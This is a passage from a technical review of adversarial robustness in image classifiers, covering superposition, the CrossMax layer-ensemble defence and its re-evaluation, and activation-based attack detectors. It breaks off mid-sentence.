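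*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026), a follow-up in the same set-up, supports this. It found that adversarially trained models represent fewer features, that the dropped features carry more interference on average than the ones kept, and that the ones kept tend to form opposite pairs. Elimadi identifies the dropped features with the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, but the match is loose because this toy data has no classes and treats every feature as equally important. A feature can be fragile there only because of where the network stored it, whereas the faint stripes in a photograph are fragile in any network that relies on them.

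"Vulnerability" in these experiments means a larger reconstruction error. The models do not classify inputs, so the results show that interference amplifies a perturbation, but not that it causes misclassification.

### Sparse autoencoders on a ResNet18

Nobody knows all the features in a real network, so researchers can't measure directly how much they overlap. Gorton and Lewis used the error of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as a proxy. They trained SAEs on ResNet18 classifiers that had been trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 attack budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. Each SAE rebuilt a layer's activations from only the 8, 16 or 32 most active features. The more robust the classifier, the smaller the error at a given number of features. They reasoned that more superposition would raise the error, because the SAE would have more features to model and more of them would be active at once. They couldn't think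 of anything other than less superposition that would reduce the error.

One possible explanation is a change in how many features each image activates. If two networks have identical feature directions, but a typical image activates 40 features in one and 10 in the other, an SAE limited to 16 features per image will reconstruct the second network's activations far better, even though the directions overlap just as much. A robust network that doesn't respond to faint patterns could well resemble the second.

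Gorton and Lewis also report channel widths that don't match a standard ResNet18. They list 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels for the classifiers' four stages, as in a ResNet-50, instead of 64, 128, 256 and 512. Comparisons between robust and ordinary classifiers would still hold if all the classifiers had the same design, but a reader can't convert the results into features per dimension without knowing which widths are right.

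Gorton and Lewis then counted how many SAE features were active on 100,000 images of each kind.

| Layer | Clean images | One-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Layer 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Layer 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Layer 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Layer 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

We would expect the jump from 126 to 351 if PGD worked by activating many interfering features, but the experiment has no random-noise control. An SAE learns to describe the activations of ordinary images, and it may need extra features to describe any unfamiliar activations. Attacked images produce unfamiliar activations if Siddiqui and Breuel are right that they create new activation patterns. PGD may also make the last layer's activations larger overall, which could push more features past their thresholds even if overlaps played no special role.

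The one-step attack is also hard to explain by interference. It activated about 30% more features in the first two rows of the table but hardly any more at layer 4, just before the classification. If interference at that layer changed the label, a successful one-step attack should activate noticeably more features there. Gorton and Lewis don't report how often either attack succeeded, so the small difference could also mean many one-step attacks failed.

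Stevinson and colleagues did include random noise in a preliminary SAE experiment. They used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and took 10,000 images that its image encoder classified correctly until an attack of 0.02 per colour value (about 5/255) changed the answer. They replaced one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. In layers 2, 5 and 8, this restored the right answer for only 1% or 2% of the attacked images. In layer 11 it restored 11%, but lowered accuracy on the clean images to 86%. Accuracy on noisy images stayed at 98% except in layer 11, where it fell to 85%.

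So the features an SAE extracts carry most of the attack's effect, and rebuilding the activations from them does not filter it out. Stevinson and colleagues also plotted how many features were active on clean, attacked and noisy images, but they present these plots as leads for later work and draw no firm conclusions from them.

Even if the SAE measurements are accurate, they test only whether robustness reduces superposition. Gorton and Lewis could not change only the superposition in a ResNet18, so, as they acknowledge, they can't tell how much superposition contributes to the vulnerability of real networks.

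### Robust networks that gain features

An independent test found that adversarial training can have the opposite effect. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured how many features a layer effectively uses. They trained an SAE on the layer and calculated $p_i$, the share of total SAE activation that belongs to feature $i$. The number of effective features is

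$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

Four features with equal shares give $F = 4$. If one feature has 97% of the activation and three others have 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2. The paper's measure of superposition is $F$ divided by the number of neurons. A value above 1 means the layer can't represent its features without interference. In toy models with known features, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true values.

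If superposition caused adversarial vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce $F$. It did for small networks and for harder tasks. On tasks with ten classes, $F$ fell by up to 60%, but on tasks with two classes it rose, up to double the original value. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, $F$ fell by up to half in the early layers, stayed about the same in the middle and rose as much as fourfold in the deep layers. In a network a quarter as wide, $F$ did not rise in the deep layers. Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity can become robust by adding features, while a network without it has to prune them.

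This counts against the claim that superposition is the main cause in general, because some networks became more robust while their number of effective features increased. It does not necessarily contradict the ResNet18 result of Gorton and Lewis, since ImageNet's thousand classes may be demanding enough to put a ResNet18 in the second group.

The measure also has limits. The ResNet-18 results compare each layer's count with that of the ordinary network, so a fourfold rise could still leave fewer effective features than neurons, and the features would not need to share dimensions. The count also leaves out how features are arranged, which mattered in the toy models. The attack strengths used in training ran from 0.1 to 0.3. If these are ℓ∞ budgets on colour values between 0 and 1, even the weakest is three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Bereska and colleagues advise using the counts only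 for comparisons and leave the exact causal link between superposition and robustness to future work.

The drop in the early layers does fit the retraining experiments of Siddiqui and Breuel, in which adversarial training of the early layers contributed most to robustness. Bereska and colleagues suggest that small perturbations may easily exploit the simple patterns early layers respond to, so a robust network would have to lose some of those features but could gain more abstract ones in its late layers without becoming less robust. They did not test this explanation.

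### Predicting an attack from the geometry

Stevinson and colleagues built a toy task that does have classes. Each input contains several numbers as evidence for each class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. For example, if each class had only one number, the input (0.9, 0.2, 0) would belong to class 1, and so would the slightly altered input (0.7, 0.4, 0). Because a formula defines the correct class, they could check after every attack whether it had changed. With photographs, researchers have to assume that a small perturbation doesn't change the correct class.

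The network maps the input to $m$ hidden numbers, $h = W_e x$, and reads one logit per class from them, $z_c = w_c^\top h$. If there are more classes than hidden numbers, the class directions $w_c$ can't all be perpendicular. To move an input from class $s$ to class $t$, an attacker wants to raise $z_t - z_s$ as much as possible. Stevinson and colleagues prove that the best perturbation of a given ℓ2 length is

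$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_t - w_s).$$

A perturbation $\delta$ changes the hidden numbers by $W_e \delta$, so it changes $z_t - z_s$ by $(w_t - w_s)^\top W_e \delta$. This is the dot product of $\delta$ with a fixed vector. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, for a given length of $\delta$, it is largest when the two point in the same direction.

An attack may therefore change the evidence for classes other than its source and target. One of their examples has three classes and two hidden numbers, and evidence for each class enters along the same direction from which the network reads it. Class 1 has direction (1, 0) and class 2 has (0, 1), so the best attack from class 1 to class 2 lowers the evidence for class 1 and raises that for class 2 by equal amounts. The attack leaves the evidence for class 3 unchanged if that class has direction (1, 1)/√2, but if its direction is (1, −1)/√2, the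 attack lowers its evidence by 1.41 times as much as it changes the evidence for each of the other two. A perturbation of the same length also moves $z_2 - z_1$ 1.41 times as far in the second case as in the first. The large change to class 3 would look arbitrary to someone who saw only the inputs and outputs.

PGD's perturbations closely matched this formula, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10 and 0.92 for 90 in 30, compared with about 0 for random directions. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula gives the gradient of $z_t - z_s$, which is the same everywhere in a linear network. An attack that follows gradients should therefore find it whether or not the features overlap. Square Attack provides stronger evidence because it uses no gradients and still reached a similarity of 0.55 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

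The better evidence comes from removing the compression. When the network had as many hidden dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions. Stevinson and colleagues then found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts at any perturbation size they tried, because every perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the correct class. When they forced one class direction to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for that class.

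They also varied the number of classes and the number of hidden dimensions separately. Under an attack of ℓ2 length 0.2, a network with ten classes in five dimensions had 87.2% robust accuracy, and one with eight classes in two dimensions had 11.1%. The less robust network had fewer classes to confuse, so the number of classes can't explain the difference. In this setting, superposition causes misclassifications.

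### Why some attacks would transfer

Rotating all the feature directions in a layer together leaves the overlaps between them unchanged. Stevinson and colleagues prove that two toy networks whose feature directions differ only by such a rotation or a reflection have the same best perturbations, even if no hidden unit represents the same thing in both. An attack should therefore transfer between networks to the extent that their features overlap in the same pattern.

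They tested this by controlling which kinds of evidence appeared together in the training data, since features that often occur together interfere most and training pushes them apart. For each kind of data, they compared 45 pairs of networks with different random starting weights. When the evidence for each class appeared independently, the networks arranged their directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When classes came in pairs that appeared together, the arrangements were more alike, and 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to appear together, the networks learned almost the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

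Gorton and Lewis use the same idea to explain how a network can learn from wrongly labelled images. On their account, a perturbation that makes the first network classify a bird as a cat contains an interfering combination of useful features, and a new network trained on such images learns something about real cats. This works only if the combination also represents a cat in the new network, so the two networks must store their features in similar patterns. The perturbations that Nakkiran designed not to transfer would exploit overlaps specific to one network.

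An explanation that covers both outcomes is hard to disprove unless someone measures the overlaps independently, as Stevinson and colleagues did in the toy networks. In their image classifiers, the overlaps between class directions were also similar across training runs, with "cat" closer to "dog", for example, but they did not measure whether attacks transferred between those classifiers.

Such a test could start from one of their results. When they fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on millions of ImageNet images, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to 100% and the shared arrangement disappeared. The class directions were evenly spaced, in a different order each time. If overlaps between class directions govern transfer, attacks should transfer poorly between these networks.

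### Widening the bottleneck in image classifiers

To test the account on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a bottleneck of 2, 3, 5 or 10 numbers just before the ten logits. For each successful attack, they estimated the perturbation's effect on the logit of each class $c$ from the gradients at the original image, and compared it with the effect predicted from the overlaps, $w_c^\top (w_t - w_s)$. They left out the original and target classes, for which the two values would match by design. In one attack that turned a truck into a car, the perturbation also lowered the "horse" logit and raised the "ship" logit, as predicted from the overlaps.

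The table shows the average correlation between the lists, the average size of the overlaps, and the accuracy of the classifiers. The attacks used a budget of 2/255.

| Bottleneck width | Average overlap | Correlation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

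The correlation falls from 0.89 to 0.16 as the bottleneck widens, which the account predicts. The same trend appears in ResNet-50 networks, whose clean accuracy stays above 94% at every width, so the trend isn't explained by poor accuracy in the narrow networks.

Part of the trend follows from arithmetic, however, because all ten logits depend on the numbers in the bottleneck. When there are only two numbers, any change that favours "car" over "truck" has to point roughly along the difference between those two class directions, which largely fixes what happens to the other eight logits. With ten numbers, the attack has many more ways to favour "car", and the predicted effects on the other classes are close to zero. A high correlation therefore shows that overlaps determine an attack's side effects, but not that the attack succeeded because of them.

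Stevinson and colleagues also ran an experiment without a bottleneck. They increased the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, until most of the variation in the final activations lay in 6 dimensions instead of 29. The correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest that standard training settings may create adversarial vulnerabilities in this way, but here too, the stronger correlation does not show that the network became less robust.

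Accuracy under attack is the more direct measure, and it barely changed with the bottleneck. Widening the bottleneck from 2 to 10 reduced the average overlap between class directions by four-fifths but raised accuracy under PGD by only 2.3 points. Of the images classified correctly before the attack, the share still classified correctly under it fell from 20% to 15%. In the toy task, giving every class its own dimension had eliminated adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues cite the small change in accuracy under attack as evidence that the vulnerability isn't a side effect of low capacity, since the wider bottleneck raised accuracy on blurred and noisy images from 50.2% to 77.2%. But the small change also implies that overlaps between class directions don't cause these transformers' vulnerability.

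Interference in earlier layers could still be the cause. The bottleneck controls only the directions for whole classes. The layers before it would hold the features for ears and muzzles, and may hold many more features than they have dimensions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the deep-network analysis correlates attacks with interference in the classification head, but does not apply the formula to features recovered from intermediate layers.

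Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. They expect it to be the main cause in networks with little capacity and a secondary one in others. Logistic regression suggests that it isn't necessary. Goodfellow and colleagues fooled a logistic regression model on 99% of images of threes and sevens, and that model has no hidden layer in which features could share dimensions. The model does combine 784 pixels into one score, which would be superposition if every pixel counted as a feature. But by that definition nearly every classifier is in superposition, so superposition could no longer explain why some are more robust than others.

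Bereska and colleagues propose testing this more directly by changing a real network's architecture to limit superposition, then measuring whether robustness improves.

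## Can intermediate layers outvote a fooled final layer?

Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained probes on the middle layers and found that they mostly still gave the right answer when an attack fooled the final layer. They therefore built a defence, "Ensemble everything everywhere", that combines the predictions of many layers, and presented it as a workshop poster at NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference. The defence is a good test of the idea because other researchers later attacked it with full knowledge of how it works.

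The defence has three parts: an input made of several noisy copies of the image, a linear classifier on each of many layers, and a rule called CrossMax that combines their logits.

### Noisy copies at several resolutions

The network receives four versions of each CIFAR image, at 32 × 32, 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 pixels, all enlarged to the same size and stacked into twelve colour channels instead of the usual three. Each version also gets random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels, and small random changes in contrast and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from human eyes, whose small involuntary movements keep changing the image on the retina.

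The low-resolution copies limit the patterns an attacker can use. Each pixel of the 4 × 4 copy is roughly the average of an 8 × 8 block of pixels in the original. A fine checkerboard that alternately raises and lowers pixels by 8/255 almost vanishes in that average, but a uniform change of 8/255 across the whole block survives in full. To affect all four copies, an attack needs coarse shapes as well as fine ones. The noise is at least three times as large as the usual attack budget.

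They started with a ResNet152 trained on ImageNet, gave it a new first layer for the twelve channels, and trained the whole network on CIFAR images for a few passes through the data. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, had to be very small, because higher rates could also give good clean accuracy but little robustness. Robust accuracy peaked early in training and then declined. They then froze the network and trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations.

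### CrossMax, step by step

The simplest way to combine several classifiers is to average their logits, but then an attacker can win by making a single layer extremely confident. CrossMax borrows from the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so an exaggerated bid doesn't set the price. Let $z_{l,c}$ be the logit that layer $l$ gives class $c$. The rule has three steps:

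$$a_{l,c} = z_{l,c} - \max_k z_{l,k}, \qquad b_{l,c} = a_{l,c} - \max_m a_{m,c}, \qquad y_c = \mathrm{median}_l \; b_{l,c}.$$

The first step subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits. The second takes each class's highest remaining score across the layers and subtracts it from all of that class's scores. The third takes each class's median score across the layers, and the class with the highest median becomes the prediction.

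Suppose three layers score the classes dog, cat and car, and an attack has made the last layer very confident of "car".

| Layer | Logits (dog, cat, car) | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4, 1, 1 | 0, −3, −3 | 0, −2, −3 |
| Second | 3, 2, 0 | 0, −1, −3 | 0, 0, −3 |
| Third | 0, 0, 9 | −9, −9, 0 | −9, −8, 0 |

The average logits are 2.3 for dog, 1 for cat and 3.3 for car, so averaging predicts "car". The CrossMax scores are 0, −2 and −3, so CrossMax predicts "dog".

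Step 1 sets the score of the top class in each layer to 0, so a top logit of 9 for "car" counts no more than a top logit of 4 for "dog". After step 2, a class's final score shows how far its score in a typical layer is below its highest score in any layer. Taking the median of the original logits would also have given "dog" here, but that method was much weaker under attack. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked an ensemble of ten ResNet18 networks at a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 4% with the plain median, 22% with CrossMax, and 0% with CrossMax's first two steps swapped.

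Step 2 makes the rule favour consistent scores across layers as well as high ones. If every layer scored "ship" exactly 20 points below that layer's top class, "ship" would finish with a score of 0 and tie with "dog". Layers differ enough that this should rarely happen.

When CrossMax combines layers of a single network, it replaces the median with a high-ranking score, such as the third highest, because the early layers are less accurate than the late ones. Unlike in a majority vote, a class then needs only three layers to rank it first to get a score of 0, the highest possible. This protects against one or two overconfident layers, but an attacker who makes three layers rank the same wrong class first can tie it with the true class, even if dozens of other layers still rank the true class first.

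### The first results

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defence at 8/255 with a version of AutoAttack for classifiers that use randomness. None of the networks in the table had adversarial training. The three checkpoints are copies of the weights saved from the last three passes through the training data.

| What CrossMax combines | CIFAR-10, reported | CIFAR-10, after second attack | CIFAR-100, reported | CIFAR-100, after second attack |
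|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one network, four resolutions) | 41.44% | 21.88% | 25.00% | 13.28% |
| Layers of one network | 53.12% | 43.75% | 46.29% | 30.08% |
| Three checkpoints | 67.97% | 59.38% | 47.66% | 37.50% |
| Three networks, each combining its layers | 71.88% | 68.75% | 48.16% | 37.32% |

The best reported results were about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, compared with 73.71% and 42.67% for the best adversarially trained networks at the time. On CIFAR-10, the multi-resolution input added about 40 percentage points, combining the layers added about 10, and combining three such networks added about 20. On CIFAR-100, the multi-resolution input and the combined layers contributed roughly equally, and combining networks added little. A small amount of adversarial training with one-step attacks raised the best results to 78.13% on CIFAR-10 and 51.28% on CIFAR-100.

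The comparison with the records is less favourable than it looks. The CIFAR-10 figures come from 128 images, so 71.88% has a standard error of about four points. RobustBench's usual rules would also exclude the defence, because its output for a given image is random. The reported figures appear to be higher than the other set because they come from feeding the attacked images back into the network, where fresh noise may restore the right answer. The lower figures seem to follow AutoAttack's normal rule, which counts an image as lost once any attack fools the classifier. Under that rule, the best CIFAR-100 result drops from about five points above the record to about five below it.

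The table also makes it harder to attribute the gain in robustness to the middle layers. Combining three checkpoints gave higher robust accuracy than combining a network's layers, on both datasets and by both measures. Checkpoints from the end of the same training run should be nearly identical and share many weaknesses. If combining them raises robust accuracy from 41% to 68%, CrossMax may be making the attack less effective without removing the adversarial examples.

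Without the multi-resolution input, the layers provided much less protection. On an ordinary ResNet152 fine-tuned for CIFAR-10, the final layer and the average of all layers both lost their robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of around 3/255. CrossMax kept some robust accuracy up to 5/255, well below the usual budget of 8/255.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan checked for gradient masking in an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network by replacing the ranked score in CrossMax with an average, which gives smoother gradients. Robust accuracy fell from 57.81% to 39.06%. They argued that accidental masking would have caused a larger drop. But masking could also explain a drop of this size, and both versions still had the random input. They also noted that attacks on the defence produced images that people could interpret, which seemed to support its robustness.

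### Attacks designed for the defence

In November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues reported in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that the defence was not robust. They tested the publicly released version, a single network that combines its own layers, and found severe gradient masking from both its randomness and the way it combines predictions. In the corrected results, adaptive attacks within the 8/255 budget reduced robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. By comparison, the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% on CIFAR-10.

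Randomness makes each gradient unreliable. The network adds new noise every time it processes an image, so a pixel change that raises the loss for one draw of the noise may lower it for the next. Attackers usually average the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation. AutoAttack's version for random classifiers uses it, but an average over too few draws can still point in a poor direction.

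The worked example shows how CrossMax makes the problem worse. Two of the three layers rank "dog" first, so its score is exactly 0, and a slight change to any logit leaves it there. The score's gradient is therefore zero, although a larger change could lower the score. The attacker can still try to raise the "car" score, but at any moment that score depends on the logits of only one or two layers. In a network with many layers, raising the score soon makes it depend on a different layer, which changes the direction of the gradient. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this effect and compared it to a game of cat and mouse. It can prevent a standard attack from finding a perturbation that fools enough layers at once, even if one exists.

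The first version of the evaluation reported near-zero robust accuracy, but its code had a bug. Stanislav Fort found the bug while trying to reproduce the attack and describes its cause in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025). The attack ran for up to 20 rounds. Within a round, the code correctly limited each colour value's change to 8/255, but each new round measured changes from the previous round's altered image instead of the original. The total change reached 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three, and could rise to 160/255, enough to turn any image grey.

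Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error in December 2024. They corrected the attack and changed the paper's title to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. The defence keeps some robustness in the corrected results, compared with almost none in the first version. The original claim still does not hold, because over four-fifths of the measured robustness on CIFAR-10 disappeared under attacks that stayed within the budget.

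The re-evaluation could not test the larger systems, including the combination of three networks behind the 72% result, because they were not publicly available. Fort separately attacked a stronger version that uses all 54 layers of the ResNet152. It kept a preliminary robust accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 when the perturbations were properly limited. If the exact figure is in the twenties, that is roughly half what the best adversarially trained network achieves, even in the stronger version's own designer's test.

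Fort also questioned whether every successful attack should count as a failure of the defence. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images and a short list of possible classes. Most people chose the attacker's class, such as "road" for a picture of a house. If a perturbation changes what people see, the original label may no longer be right. But two selected images aren't enough to show how often this happens. The low resolution of CIFAR images and the short list of options may also have influenced the audience.

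### Other defences that use middle layers

Using middle layers to correct the final one predates CrossMax. *FACM* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) attaches an auxiliary classifier to each of several intermediate layers, then trains small correction modules that each combine an auxiliary classifier's output with the final layer's. A second kind of module uses an autoencoder to redraw the image before the network classifies it, with the auxiliary classifiers' outputs as extra information. For each image, a decision network gives every module a weight. The system then picks a few modules at random, favoring those with higher weights, and averages their outputs.

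Yang and colleagues offer a proof that adversarial examples affect the intermediate layers less than the last one. It compares the set of images that the first few classifiers all get right with the smaller set that the final classifier also gets right. An attack that fools the final classifier moves the image out of the smaller set, but the image may still be in the larger one. This shows that the earlier classifiers can still be right, especially when the perturbation is only just large enough to fool the final one, but not that they will be right when an attacker tries to fool them too.

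The paper's experiments test this gap by comparing attackers who know only the ordinary classifier (a grey-box setting) with attackers who also know the correction system. On CIFAR-10, under PGD with perturbations limited to only 2/255, accuracy was 11.32% in the grey-box setting and 0.61% when the attacker knew both. (Another table in the paper gives 25.62% for what seems to be the same grey-box test.) Under DeepFool, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, accuracy fell from 77.61% in the grey-box setting to 13.41% when the attacker knew both. DeepFool stops just after the ordinary classifier changes its answer, so even a small correction can restore the label if the attacker didn't account for the correction system.

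These white-box tests used standard attacks on the whole system, not an attack designed around its random choice of modules. Even so, they show that most of the benefit against gradient attacks depends on the attacker not knowing about the defence. The system did better against the gradient-free Square Attack, with 70.3% accuracy at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255). PGD almost always succeeds with less than a sixth of that budget, so the high score probably means that the random choice of modules disrupted the search.

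Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, used middle layers without training any extra classifiers. They averaged the activations of each class's training images after every residual block, a small group of layers with its own shortcut connection. The averages for each class form what they call a feature path through the network. To classify a new image, the method finds the class average closest in angle to the image's activations at each block.

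The system checks whether the image's path through the network looks normal. If it does, the ordinary classifier gives the answer. Otherwise, blocks 2, 3 and 4 each vote for the closest class, and if all three disagree, block 4's vote is used. On CIFAR-10, a standard ResNet-18 with this system had 80.01% clean accuracy and 46.1% accuracy under attack, compared with 92.24% and 4.9% for the network alone. An adversarially trained version had 78.48% clean accuracy and 50.74% under attack.

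Sun and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks have an inherent robustness that previous work overlooked. However, they attacked the ordinary classifier, using 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255, and report no attack on the combined system. The 46.1% therefore isn't comparable with the adversarially trained network's score, which is normally measured by attacking the network that gives the answer. They also used attacked images to select the most accurate blocks, although they describe the method as needing no prior information about attacks.

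An adaptive attack would be easy to set up because the similarity between an image's activations and a class average has a gradient with respect to the pixels. PGD could use it to lower the similarity to the true class at blocks 2, 3 and 4 while also fooling the final layer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had already reduced middle-layer probes to 0% accuracy by attacking them one at a time. This suggests the method would lose accuracy under an adaptive attack, but only running the attack would show how much.

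### Why the layers can fail together

The attacks in the probe experiments each targeted a single layer. An attacker who faces a vote can instead look for one perturbation that raises the loss of every layer's classifier $g_l$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_l L(g_l(x + \delta), y).$$

If the layers have different weaknesses, the attacker has to use the same pixel changes against all of them. Suppose three layers' classifiers are linear and give every colour value a weight of the same size, with signs that are unrelated from layer to layer. An attack on the first layer alone would move every colour value in the direction that hurts that layer. An attack on all three can move each value in the direction that hurts at least two of them.

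For each layer, the majority direction is harmful for three-quarters of the colour values and helpful for the other quarter. The joint attack therefore has half the effect on each layer that a dedicated attack would have (3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2). With a budget of 8/255, it damages each of the three layers as much as a dedicated attack with a budget of 4/255. That is probably enough to fool ordinary networks, since Crawford and colleagues cut the accuracy of one such network on CIFAR-10 to 3.7% with a budget of 3/255.

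More independent layers would make the attack harder. With 53 unrelated layers, the attack's effect on each drops to about 11% of what an attack on that layer alone would achieve, equivalent to attacking it with a budget of only 0.9/255. But the layers of a real network are not that independent. In Fort and Lakshminarayanan's ResNet152, an attack on one layer mainly affected its own group (early, middle or late), so 54 layers may act more like three independent votes. In the linear example, three votes double the budget an attacker needs. CrossMax without the multi-resolution input had a similar effect, raising the budget at which robust accuracy disappeared from around 3/255 to more than 5/255, though some of that gain may have come from gradient masking.

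Combining separate networks may not solve the problem, because attacks often transfer between them. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, note that most ensemble defences remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks. They studied ensembles in which each network learns a different yes-or-no division of the classes, and the pattern of answers identifies the class. These ensembles were more robust than ordinary ensembles of convolutional networks, and adversarial training made them more robust still.

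A defender could also make every layer's classifier robust before combining them. Yang and colleagues tried this with an adversarially trained network, training the auxiliary classifiers and correction modules to resist attacks too. The middle layers added almost nothing to the already robust network. With the correction system, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack went from 47.2% to 47.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 21.7% to 22.0% on CIFAR-100.

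## Can internal features reveal that an image was perturbed?

The layer vote of Fort and Lakshminarayanan lost most of its measured robustness under adaptive attacks. But a detector has an easier task, because it only has to flag that an image was perturbed, not recover the true label. The system can then refuse the image or pass it to a person.

### Scoring how unusual the activations are

Most detectors that use activations score a new image by how far its activations lie from those of clean training images at one or more layers, and reject it if the score is above a threshold. Carrara, Falchi and colleagues built two detectors this way. The first finds an image's nearest neighbours among the training images at one layer. The second measures the image's distance from fixed reference points at every layer. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, from 2018, also compares neighbours at every layer, and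 shows them to the user to explain the prediction.

The Mahalanobis detector, which Lee and colleagues introduced in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), takes into account how much clean activations normally vary. As *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes it, the method fits a normal distribution to each class's clean activations, with a mean $\mu_c$ for class $c$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

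$$M(x) = \min_c \, (h(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_c).$$

Suppose clean activations have a standard deviation of 1 along one direction and 0.1 along another, and the two vary independently. A shift of 0.5 from the class mean adds 0.25 to the score in the first direction and 25 in the second. The detector is therefore most sensitive to changes in directions where ordinary images vary little. This should work well if Siddiqui and Breuel are right that attacked images produce activation patterns that ordinary images don't.

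The designer sets the threshold using clean images not used in the fitting. If the threshold is the 95th percentile of their scores, about 5% of clean images will cause a false alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but refuses more clean images. Even a 5% false-alarm rate can be too high when attacks are rare. Suppose attackers altered 100 out of 100,000 images. A detector that catches 95% of attacks will flag 95 of those and 4,995 clean images, so fewer than 2% of its alarms will be real.

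The Mahalanobis detector does well against attacks that are not designed to evade it. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports its AUROC, the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one (guessing gives 50%). For a CIFAR-10 network, the AUROC was 99.9% under the one-step gradient-sign attack, 83.4% under DeepFool, and 84.9% under an attack by Carlini and Wagner. The last two attacks look for the smallest change that alters the label.

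### Attacks that include the detector

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers, first with an attacker who didn't know about the detector and then with one who did. Their attack looks for an image $x'$ that minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} z_i - z_t, \; -\kappa\Big),$$

where $t$ is the target class and $c$ balances the two terms. With $\kappa = 0$, the second term stops falling once the target class has the highest logit. With $\kappa = 5$, it keeps falling until the target leads by 5, which produces a high-confidence adversarial example.

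An attacker can fool a detector as well as the classifier by treating "adversarial" as one more class. If the detector is a network whose output $D(x')$ is positive for suspicious images, the extra class gets the logit $(D(x') + 1) \max_i z_i$, where $z_i$ are the classifier's ordinary logits. For example, if the highest ordinary logit is 10, the extra class has the highest logit when $D(x') = 0.2$, because its logit is 12, but not when $D(x') = -0.2$, because its logit is then 8. An attack that gives the target class the highest logit in this combined function therefore fools both the classifier and the detector.

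One of the ten detectors was a second network that read the output of the first residual block of a CIFAR-10 classifier. It caught 99% of simple attacks such as the gradient-sign step. It caught only 81% of the stronger attacks, even though they were not designed to evade it, and it also flagged 28% of clean images. An attacker who knew about the detector evaded it completely by increasing the average ℓ2 change from 0.169 to 0.227, and the altered images still looked the same as the originals.

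Another detector measured how densely clean training images of the predicted class surround a new image in the last hidden layer. It used that layer because late layers capture high-level information about an image. But on CIFAR-10, 80% of attacked images had a higher density than the originals, so they looked more typical of their new class than the originals did of their true class. I think this is the most discouraging of the ten results for a defence based on abstract features, since such features ought to be clearest in the last hidden layer. The detector did work on MNIST against an attacker who didn't know about it. Evading it there raised the average ℓ2 change from 2.05 to 3.81, a level at which people begin to notice the perturbation.

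The detector that held up best used dropout, which switches off random units each time the network runs. It flagged an image if the output varied too much over 30 runs, and it caught 95% of attacks on CIFAR-10 that didn't account for it. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed because the gradients of the combined function were badly scaled, and 60% of the images were still detected. They then summed the attack loss over many fixed dropout patterns, which evaded the detector 98% of the time. The average ℓ2 change grew fivefold to 1.1, which is still invisible but more than twice the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. If the attack had been held to that budget, the detector might have protected a fair number of images. The other nine detectors gave less protection, and Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known property reliably separates adversarial examples from ordinary images.

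The Mahalanobis detector came out a year later. Lee and colleagues did test it against an attacker who knew its parameters, but that attacker generated meaningless images that scored as typical of a class, and did not perturb photographs. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports a stronger adaptive attack. Because the distance has a gradient, the attacker can add it to the loss and minimise

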